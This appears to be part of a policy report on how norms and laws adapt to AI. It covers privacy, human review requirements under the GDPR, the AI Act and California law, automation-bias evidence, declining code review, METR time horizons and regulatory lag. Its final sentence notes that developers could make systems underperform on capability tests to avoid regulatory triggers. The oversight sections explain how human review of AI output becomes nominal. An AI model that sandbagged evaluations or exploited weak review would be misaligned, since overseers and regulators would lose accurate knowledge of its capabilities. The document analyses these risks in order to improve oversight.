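Many families now share their locations all day by choice, so the line has moved for at least some uses. Advertising that follows people around the web also survived, but it is less clear that people came to accept it. In 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. Most users had lived with tracking for a decade, but they refused it when they could do so with one tap.

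Seberger, Shklovski and colleagues (2022), in *Still Creepy After All These Years*, investigated why people keep using apps that make them uncomfortable. They asked 751 people to imagine using a music-identification app, and varied how it invaded their privacy and whether it offered privacy controls. People who felt more discomfort were less inclined to keep using the app. But the discomfort was apparently not enough to put them off when the description of its data use was vague and matched what they expected of ordinary apps. Seberger and colleagues conclude that discomfort has become a normal part of using apps.

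The app was imaginary, and the researchers measured intentions rather than behaviour. Their explanation still fits Apple's experience better than the idea that people had come to approve of tracking. It also shows how a norm could appear to settle through use without anyone endorsing it, which is one danger of habituation during gradual adaptation. Download figures can't distinguish users who like an app's behaviour from those who have given up objecting. Researchers could tell the two groups apart by offering people an easy way to refuse and counting how many do.

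### Whether disgust points to harm

The bioethicist Leon Kass argued against human cloning in 1997 by appealing to "the wisdom of repugnance", the idea that people can sense a wrong they can't put into words. Others have appealed to disgust for causes that look worse in hindsight. *Harm mediates the disgust immorality link* cites the psychologist Paul Cameron, who argued against same-sex marriage by describing gay sex in disgusting terms. Its experiments suggest that people who judge a disgusting act immoral do so largely because they see harm in it, even if the act was supposed to be harmless. People disgusted by a technology may therefore believe that it hurts someone, and they can check that belief.

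Kass himself had opposed in vitro fertilisation in 1971, seven years before the first baby conceived that way was born. He argued partly that nobody could know the risks to the child. More than ten million births have since largely answered that worry about performance. The feeling that the procedure was unnatural, an objection of principle, also faded in most countries, even though the evidence did not answer it.

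People came to accept snapshot cameras, but they also made rules for them. After Kodak began selling a cheap hand-held camera in 1888, Americans complained about "Kodak fiends" who photographed strangers on beaches. Two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, wrote in 1890 that instantaneous photographs had invaded private life, and they argued for a legal right to privacy. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against a young woman whose portrait a flour company had put on its posters without her consent. In response, the legislature passed a law the next year against using people's pictures in advertising without permission. Some of the early complaints about cameras were about conduct that the rules now forbid.

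People almost reversed their view of caller ID. When phone companies introduced it around 1990, critics saw it as an intrusion on callers, and a Pennsylvania court ruled it illegal. Today many people won't answer a call from a hidden number. They decided that the person answering has a stronger claim to know who is calling than the caller has to stay anonymous. The same reasoning is behind requiring an AI agent to identify itself to a roofer.

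Early discomfort about location tracking turned out to be justified, even though people now share their locations freely with relatives, because the harm came mostly from the trade in location data. In 2019 journalists found that bounty hunters could buy the locations of American mobile phones through a chain of companies supplied by the phone networks. In 2021 a Catholic news site used commercially available data from a dating app to track the movements of a senior priest, who resigned.

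Face recognition has a similar record. Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from the internet and sold police a tool for searching them. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for a theft he had not committed, after a face recognition system wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a blurry security video. Before such arrests, people uneasy about having their faces in a database would have found it hard to name anyone this had harmed.

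Some harmful uses also cause no disgust. From the 1920s, shoe shops in America and Europe used X-ray machines to show customers the bones of their feet inside new shoes, and children loved it. The machines gave off radiation that nobody could see or feel, and in 1957 Pennsylvania became the first state to ban them. A chatbot that flatters its users may be more like the X-ray machine than the glasses on the train, because people enjoy it.

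These are a few cases that historians and journalists happened to write about, so they can't show how often disgust is right, but they do suggest what to look for. Where discomfort faded without much harm, people had mostly objected to something strange whose effects they could later observe. Location data and face databases did harm when people's information went to buyers they never met, and contextual integrity can identify that kind of harm even when nobody feels it. Constellation Research's *The Triumphs and Failings of "The Creepy Test"* argues that creepiness is useful in privacy debates for noticing a possible problem and starting a conversation, but that critics should move quickly to objective criteria because they are easy to dismiss if "creepy" is the worst they can say.

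### Manners between people and machines

Some uses of AI feel wrong because a machine is filling a human role. People expect a therapist, a boss and a friend to each behave in particular ways, and it isn't obvious which of those expectations apply to an AI in the same role.

Reinecke and Earp, with three colleagues, proposed a way to find out in *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (2025). They build on earlier work that describes relationships by four functions:

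- *Care* means helping someone because they need it, without keeping count.
- *Transaction* means keeping track of benefits so that both sides are treated fairly.
- *Hierarchy* means that one side has authority over the other.
- *Mating* covers sex and the search for a partner.

People expect different things from different kinds of relationships. In an earlier study, Americans expected strong care between siblings, little transaction or hierarchy, and no mating. Expectations like these predicted how other people would judge particular acts. For example, refusing a reasonable order seemed worse from an employee than from a friend, while ignoring someone's emotional needs seemed worse from a friend. The expectations were a better predictor of these judgments than how closely related the two people were or how close they felt.

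With AI, the functions of relationships, such as care, exchange and hierarchy, become uncertain. Reinecke and Earp assume that AI systems will not become sentient in the foreseeable future. If so, a companion chatbot has no needs for its user to care about and can't really benefit from a fair exchange, though the company behind it can. People might still treat an AI as its role suggests, by comforting a chatbot that says it is sad or obeying a software supervisor. Some evidence indicates that people act as if AI systems want things such as money, while denying that the systems want them.

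Reinecke and Earp propose having one group of participants rate how far an AI friend, teacher or assistant should serve each function. Another group would then judge scenes, such as a companion teasing a user for being sad or encouraging him. If the ratings predicted the judgments, they would show researchers the norms for each role. The proposal includes no results yet.

Eriksson and colleagues' ratings give a preliminary idea of where people draw the line, though they did not design their survey to find it. People partly accepted AI in caring roles, rating emotional support in a crisis 4.25, relying on an AI psychologist as the main source of help 3.14, and a robot that looks after children 1.89. They rejected romance with AI and were reluctant to let AI have authority over people, rating AI that reviews employees' performance and decides on promotions 3.64.

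In the other direction, people favoured being polite to AI while keeping control over it. They approved of thanking an AI system and of apologising to one (5.25), and disapproved of being consistently rude to a voice assistant (2.82). They also approved of an organisation shutting down a system that claimed to be conscious and asked to go on existing (5.24), and of a person deleting a companion that asked not to be "killed" (4.75). Someone who believes that politeness is a good habit and that the machine feels nothing could consistently hold all of these views. Eriksson and colleagues see a tension between them, which would become acute if people came to think the machine might feel something.

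Privacy norms also depend on roles. Respecting a friend's privacy means something different from respecting an employee's, and Reinecke and Earp give the example of people who might tell an AI system too much because it seems like a friend. A widower who confides in a companion chatbot speaks under the norms of friendship, while the company that stores his words operates under a contract. If the company used what he said about his wife's death to sell him something, it would break those norms of friendship, even if the chatbot had told him it was AI.

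Legislators have begun to settle some of these norms without waiting for the research. New York will bar chatbots from claiming human emotions when they talk to minors. Reinecke and Earp raise the possibility that people who get used to AI in a role may come to expect other people to behave like it, which no law addresses. A companion chatbot never gets tired or changes the subject to its own problems. A teenager who has learned from one what a friend is like may find his human friends inconsiderate, and neither a label nor a ban on romance would reveal that his expectations had changed.

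## Whether a required human decision-maker keeps people in control

Americans surveyed by Eriksson and colleagues opposed, on average, letting AI hire people or set criminal sentences without human review. Several laws now require a person to take part in decisions like these. That person might review the case and overrule the software, or might approve hundreds of its recommendations a day without reading them.

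### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them about as seriously, as the refusal of a loan can. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their side and contest the result. Wrongly refusing a €40 refund probably wouldn't be serious enough to count, but cutting off a customer's broadband over a debt she doesn't owe might be.

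Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone approve whatever the software recommends. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An Amsterdam appeal court took a similar view in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their involvement little more than symbolic. Later that year the Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if lenders draw strongly on it.

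Drivers and borrowers have to go to court to get such a ruling, and only the company knows how long its reviewers spent on each case. Article 22 sets no minimum for review time or for the share of mistakes reviewers must catch.

The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi, an association of digital-rights groups, calls the article one of the regulation's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions. Member states appeared to have dropped the change from an early compromise text, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). They agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Article 22 stays as it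 is until the Council and Parliament agree.

### Article 14 and the design of the system

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of what the article calls *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in it.

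Article 14's strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and assessing benefit claims, but probably not the broadband company's refunds. Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that member states' representatives confirmed a deal in May to change the high-risk obligations and their timetable. The resulting law postponed Article 14 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a benefits office in the EU can use software that Article 14 would require the provider to redesign, although Article 22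 still applies to the office's decisions.

### California's law on firing by software

Governor Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text reprinted in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employee must get a separate written notice that the employer relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated its output. She can then ask for a description of her own data that the system used.

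The person who corroborates the decision may use the same data as the software. Suppose a system recommends dismissing a delivery driver because the camera in his van recorded twelve episodes of dangerous driving. A manager who opens the log will find twelve episodes and can corroborate the recommendation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) describes a company whose cameras penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, an error that the log alone might never reveal. That June analysis covered a version of the bill that required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", but the legislature later removed those words.

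The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the statute doesn't define "primarily relies". An employer who claims that a manager's judgment came first would avoid both the corroboration and the notice. SB 947 makes this harder, because once the state labour commissioner or a public prosecutor shows that software was used to make the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. Penalties are only $500 per violation. According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors.

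### How often reviewers catch AI's mistakes

All three laws assume that a person who looks at the software's output will notice when it is wrong. In a flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues (1999), students without an automated aid noticed 97% of certain events, while students with an aid noticed only 59% of the same events when it failed to alert them. People also follow wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions they were told came from AI. The least experienced gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

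Training helps less than the AI Act's emphasis on awareness suggests. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI diagnosed written cases with a chatbot's advice. Those given advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73%, compared with 85% for those given sound advice. Since all the doctors were trained, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. Practice with failures may be more useful than a course. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner and colleagues with only 24 participants, trainees who had seen an automated aid go wrong later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, though not always thoroughly enough.

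People also catch more mistakes when they have more time. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found that people rejected wrong suggestions about half the time when they had ten seconds to decide and about two thirds of the time when they had twenty-five. In another experiment by Skitka and colleagues (2000), participants were less prone to automation bias if they had to account for the accuracy of their decisions. A reviewer whose manager counts only closed cases has an incentive to put speed ahead of accuracy.

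Disagreeing with software usually takes more work than agreeing with it. Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI's suggestions in an annotation task. People who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than people who only had to flag them. Many offices similarly let employees approve a recommendation with a click but require them to write a paragraph to overrule it.

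Human reviewers can do worse when the AI they work with is more accurate. Dell'Acqua (2022) gave 181 professional recruiters advice on job applications from either a more or a less accurate AI. Those with the more accurate AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately. Rare errors are also hard to spot. When Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images for a particular kind of object, they missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Fewer errors may still reach the public because the AI makes fewer, but the reviewer contributes less and less to that result.

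Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better. A legal requirement for a human decision-maker therefore can't be justified by accuracy alone, at least for tasks that software already does better.

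These experiments are limited as evidence about real offices. Most participants knew little about the cases and had nothing to lose by being wrong, and researchers often planted far more errors than a working system would make.

### Ben Green's critique

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted decisions made by software alone, some stressed that officials could depart from the software's advice, and others required meaningful human input. Citing experimental evidence, Green argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. He also thought the policies could do harm, because they make it acceptable for governments to adopt flawed or controversial systems without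 fixing the flaws. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult a commercial risk score when sentencing offenders, although the company kept its method secret from both judges and defendants. The court allowed this partly because judges kept discretion over the sentence, which it said the score must not determine. It also required written warnings about the score, but the experiments above give little reason to expect a warning to change much.

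Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would review and approve the justification before the agency could use the system. This would shift the burden from the officials who use the software to the managers who bought it.

Officials who decide alone also make mistakes and show prejudice. If an agency had to prove that its oversight worked before adopting software, as Green's standard requires, it might keep a worse system of unaided decisions for years. The fairest comparison is therefore between the same official's decisions with and without the software. An agency could compare the two in a trial before adopting the system.

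### Twice the output, fewer human reviews

Reviewers in laboratory studies usually have only one task and enough time for it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at work in a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The data covered 196,212 *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of it.

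In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, compared with 21.2 in early 2025. The company also had more active developers, so the total rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer's load about doubled.

The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month but roughly doubled the number of approvals without comments. For every 100 pull requests the company had before the target, it later had 310. Roughly 11 of the original 100 had no human review, compared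 with about 99 of the 310.

Despite this, the company merged about the same share of pull requests as before and did not revert a larger share. One explanation is that much of the earlier human review had caught little, so the company lost little by cutting it. But neither rate is a good measure of what reviewers catch. The merge rate stays high if reviewers stop objecting, and developers revert a change only after noticing a fault serious enough to undo it. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to fix more bugs soon after merging AI-written code. They found no sign of this, but they couldn't link fixes to the changes that caused the bugs. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that they can't rule out hidden defects, incidents or code that becomes harder to maintain.

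The company was unusually favourable to AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other companies may not see the same rise in output. Reviewers there did check AI's code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to a decision. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared five coding agents and found that four drew more comments on average than human authors did, though all five had their work merged faster.

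Other evidence suggests that review suffers most where one person produces a great deal with AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects at 224 organisations, many of them prominent AI developers. Humans reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. But for "fleet operators", who produce a great deal with AI, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects closed without any explicit review. Among these, pull requests from the contributors who knew the code least got less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse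 of the pattern for code written without AI.

### The arithmetic of review time

Suppose the broadband company has four employees who each spend six hours a day checking its software's refund decisions. Together they have 1,440 minutes a day, which gives them six minutes per decision if there are 240 decisions. If the software starts handling 480 a day and the company hires nobody, they have three minutes for each.

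Now suppose a proper check takes five minutes and catches 80% of mistakes, and a hurried glance catches none. The employees can properly check 288 decisions a day, and the other 192 go out unchecked.

| | 240 decisions a day | 480 decisions a day | 480 a day, with software half as likely to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes available per decision | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Decisions properly checked | 240 | 288 | 288 |
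| Software's mistakes | 12 (5%) | 24 (5%) | 12 (2.5%) |
| Mistakes caught | 9.6 | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| Mistakes that reach customers | 2.4 | 12.5 | 6.2 |

Output doubled, but the number of mistakes that reached customers rose about fivefold. If the software were wrong half as often, customers would still get more than twice as many mistakes as before. The error rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1% to bring the number of mistakes back to 2.4. These figures are invented, and real reviewers catch some mistakes at a glance, but the company can expect a similar result whenever output grows faster than the time available to check it.

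People can follow a rule requiring a human decision-maker while barely reviewing what an algorithm recommends. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had signed refusals for more than 300,000 claims flagged by an algorithm over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report.

### What a named person adds

Someone who accepts all of this evidence can still want a named person responsible for each decision, for reasons other than catching errors. A court can question a manager about why she dismissed a driver, and her employer or a professional body can discipline her, but they can't usefully do either to a model. The person can also stop the system, which is easier than spotting each mistake because a sudden rise in complaints may be enough to show that something is wrong.

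Appeals are probably the strongest part of the case for requiring a human decision-maker. A reviewer who checks hundreds of decisions a day has no reason to suspect any one of them. On appeal, she looks at a single decision, and the customer tells her where the software went wrong, perhaps with a bank statement that the software didn't have. A conversation with a human agent, like the one AB 1609 guarantees, is useful in the same way only if the agent can reverse the decision.

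An appeal helps only the person who makes it, and an organisation can lose appeals without changing its practice. From 2015, the Australian government used a simple automated method, now known as Robodebt, that averaged welfare recipients' annual income across the year to claim money back from them. In 2017, tribunal members began ruling that such debts had no legal basis. The government accepted the rulings in those cases but kept using the method until late 2019.

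Responsibility can also end up with the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human nearest to an automated system a *moral crumple zone*, because that person absorbs the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The employee with three minutes per refund would be an obvious person to blame, although her manager doubled the caseload. A law meant to make a person answer for decisions should therefore name someone who can hire reviewers or switch the software off. Keeping people in posts with that authority would also preserve some of the human participation that Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing.

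### Designs that make the duty more than formal

A reviewer who decides before seeing the software's answer can't be swayed by it. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and similar ways of making people think for themselves in a study of 199 participants. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they got the advice with an explanation, but they liked the designs less. But Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that, among 19 veterinary radiologists, those who recorded their own view first were less likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Deciding first also takes as long as working without software, so an organisation would have to reserve it for decisions, such as dismissals, where a mistake is serious.

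Organisations can also concentrate human time where it is most useful. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, software scored mammograms for the risk of cancer, then two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read the rest. Lång and colleagues (2023) reported that this cut the radiologists' reading by 44% compared with having two people read every mammogram, and that it detected at least as many cancers. Another way is to let software approve requests but leave refusals to people. A Californian law in force since 2025 requires a licensed health professional to make any decision that denies care as medically unnecessary. If the broadband company's software granted refunds by itself and recommended refusing 200 of the 480 claims, the company's four employees would have about seven minutes for each refusal. The company would lose some money on undeserved refunds, but customers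 would not lose money through the software's mistakes.

To measure how well the software and its reviewers work together, a company could have employees who haven't seen the software's answers decide a random sample of cases independently, then compare the results. If 300 cases contain no mistake, the true error rate is probably below 1%. A company can also test its reviewers by planting errors, as American airport security does when it projects images of weapons onto the X-rays of real luggage. Planted errors show whether a reviewer who approves everything has excellent software or has stopped reading, which merge rates and approval rates can't show.

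He and colleagues recommend that companies plan for review as they plan for output. Companies would set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and keep track of code that nobody reads any more. These measures would make managers, who control the workload, responsible for review along with the reviewers.

Independent audits prevent a company from evaluating its own tools, if it can't opt out of them. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit. Researchers checked 391 employers in the city and found audits from only 18. That doesn't prove the rest broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer in California will likewise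 decide whether it "primarily relies" on software, at least until a prosecutor asks for proof.

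## Whether rules can keep pace with capability

Reviewers at the software company fell behind within a year because output grew faster than the time they had to check it. Legislatures can fall behind AI in the same way. How far they fall behind depends on how fast AI systems improve, how fast people adopt them and how long it takes to make a rule.

### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure comes from METR, the nonprofit whose researchers worked inside Anthropic in autumn 2026. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the time a person needs. The system's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

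A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long a system can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. The odds of success also vary among tasks of similar length, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

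*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the length of tasks that leading models can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months. Over a year, the tasks would become about 3.3 times as long at the seven-month rate and eight times as long at the four-month rate.

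Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. Only 31 of those 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

The trend in AI time horizons is more robust than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which the blogger had no data to check. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are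 about equally hard for AI, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Time horizons also differ between kinds of work. In January, METR (2026) estimated that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a system to use a computer by looking at the screen, as some shopping agents do. In METR's November tests, its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

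In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam makes the strongest case that the METR trend is misleading. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on tasks their own employees gave to AI. The AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes long at Google. Estimates based on METR's scale were 33 times OpenAI's figure. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But people may give a system harder work as it improves, which would hold these figures down.

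### How fast people take it up

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. The share that had done so rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to just under 10% in August 2025, doubling roughly every year and a half. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, it would have grown about tenfold over the same 23 months. After August 2025, the Bureau widened its question to cover any business function, and the reported share jumped to about 18%, so the newer figures aren't directly comparable with the older ones.

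People who want norms to settle through use can cite the Census figures, since most firms had not yet had to decide how to supervise AI. Skeptics of gradual adaptation can respond with METR's figures, because a firm that starts using AI in 2027 will start with systems that early adopters' habits weren't made for.

Which figure matters more depends on how a use of AI causes harm. The Census figures work well for refund software, which harms customers only after a company installs it. They leave out fraudsters who clone voices and teenagers who use companion chatbots, and they count a firm where one bookkeeper drafts letters with AI the same as a firm that has automated its complaints department. Neither measure handles agents well, since the roofer could receive thirty automated enquiries a week even if very few homeowners use agents.

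### From first use to a rule

The delays below run from the month when a well-known product reached the public, which is only a rough sign of wide use.

| Kind of AI | First wide use | Rule in effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company chatbots | April 2016, Facebook opens Messenger to companies' bots | July 2019, California's bot law, for sales and elections only | 39 months |
| General-purpose chatbots | November 2022, ChatGPT | May 2024, Utah, disclosure only if the customer asks | 17 months |
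| General-purpose chatbots | November 2022, ChatGPT | August 2026, Article 50(1) | 44 months |
| Phone bots | November 2018, Duplex on Google's Pixel phones | August 2026, Article 50(1) | 92 months |
| Companion chatbots | November 2017, Replika | November 2025, New York's first companion law | 96 months |
| Generated images | August 2022, Stable Diffusion | January 2023, China's rules on "deep synthesis" | 5 months |
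| Generated images | August 2022, Stable Diffusion | August 2026, Article 50(4) on deep fakes | 47 months |
| Agents | July 2025, ChatGPT agent | August 2026, Article 50(1), as the Commission's guidelines read it | 12 months |

The starting dates are debatable. New York's companion law took 38 months instead of 96 if the count starts in September 2022, when Character.AI opened to the public. China looks very fast partly because its officials had published a draft in January 2022, with face-swapping apps in mind, and were still finishing it when image generators arrived. China's delay is five years if the count starts with the first popular face-swapping program in early 2018.

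Narrow rules tend to come sooner, and Utah's took effect 27 months before the EU's Article 50. The delay for agents was short for a different reason, since the EU already had a rule for systems that interact with people and the Commission only had to decide that it covered agents.

### Article 50 measured in doublings

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and Article 50 applied 24 months later. Over that period, the length of tasks AI could complete would have grown 64-fold if it doubled every four months, or about 11-fold if it doubled every seven. Half-hour tasks would have grown to about 5½ hours at the slower rate and to 32 hours at the faster one, though 32 hours is well beyond the range in which METR trusted its own measurements.

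This arithmetic applies only to the length of software tasks. Social effects, such as the number of customers a chatbot misleads, don't necessarily grow 64-fold too.

The drafting history of the EU's AI Act suggests that rules need less updating when they cover encounters between people and machines than when they cover a technology for generating content. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released. Its draft already required systems that interact with people to disclose that they are AI, and that duty covers ChatGPT without any change of substance. The draft did not require machine-readable marks in generated content. Legislators added that duty during the negotiations, after generators had spread.

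The two years were partly meant to give companies time to prepare, but they had little to work from until the Code of Practice on marking and labelling came out, less than eight weeks before the duties began.

### Ways to adjust faster

The quickest way to regulate a new system is to interpret an existing law as covering it. In January 2024, some New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone calls, announced that a 1991 law restricting calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" covers voices made by AI. Callers therefore need consent and must identify who is responsible for the message, but they don't have to say that the voice is AI.

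Rules made this way offer less legal certainty. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that trial courts don't have to follow the agency's reading of that law, so any of them could reject a ruling that took days to make. The Commission's guidelines on agents have the same weakness, but Belitz, in the Conventus Law article, still expects regulators to follow them closely. A provider then has to build for a rule that no parliament voted on and a court may reject.

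Voluntary codes backed by law take longer but can go into technical detail. Drafting the Article 50 Code took about seven months, from November 2025 to June 2026. Belitz thinks companies that don't sign it will face roughly the same engineering costs as those that do, without the reassurance of having signed.

Companies that can send staff to meetings have more say in such codes. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that developers of general-purpose models had special workshops with the drafters of an earlier EU code, while other participants had much less access. Industry influence doesn't always weaken the result. A draft of the Article 50 Code would have required signatories that develop models to build marking into them, while the Commission's draft guidelines only encouraged it.

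A law can also set dates for its own review. Under Article 112 of the AI Act, the Commission must consider each year whether to amend the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. It must report on Article 50's transparency duties by August 2028 and every four years after that. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows more than a hundredfold in four years. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on developers of the most powerful models, a state department must recommend every year from 2027 whether to update the definitions of the models and developers the law covers.

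Legislators can ignore the report a review produces, but they act faster when a bill is already under negotiation. After users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised pictures of real women in large numbers around the start of 2026, the EU added a ban on systems that make such pictures to the omnibus law it was then negotiating. The same law postponed the duty to design high-risk systems for human oversight by at least sixteen months. Each time a law is reopened, companies get another chance to argue for weaker rules, and those that had prepared for the original date gained nothing by preparing early.

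Expiry dates force a decision, because a rule lapses unless somebody renews it. Utah's 2024 AI law was due to expire in May 2025. After a year of use, the legislature extended it to July 2027 and, in the same session, narrowed the duty to disclose. New York City's one-year limit on AI in classrooms works similarly. But firms can't tell whether they are building a notice for one year or ten, and protection can lapse because a legislature was busy. Industry also needs only to block a renewal, which is easier than winning a repeal.

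The last method is to write stricter duties now and have them take effect when AI reaches a certain level of capability. Skladany suggests several versions, such as a ban on training models on data about human behavioural weaknesses once the models pass a chosen benchmark. He also proposes laws that branch on research findings. Such a law would restrict children's access to AI if research showed that it harms them, as social media may have done, and start public funding if research showed that it helps them learn. Someone would have to declare which branch applied, perhaps while researchers still disagreed.

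Existing laws that add duties as AI grows more capable mostly use computing power as a stand-in for capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a figure the European Commission can change without a new law. Other laws count users. The EU's Digital Services Act keeps its heaviest duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users. User counts are easy to understand, but the duties start only after a product has spread, and small companies with dangerous products are left out. California dropped a user threshold from its law on marking AI-generated content in September 2026.

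A trigger based on measured capability would be closer to what legislators care about. Suppose a law imposed extra duties on systems with a time horizon above eight hours. METR's horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, so the duties might start about five months early or late if horizons double every four months, or eight months if they double every seven. That error is tolerable compared with a 24-month wait. However, a 40-hour threshold would have been useless until METR had longer tasks, and developers would have a reason to make their systems do badly on the test.

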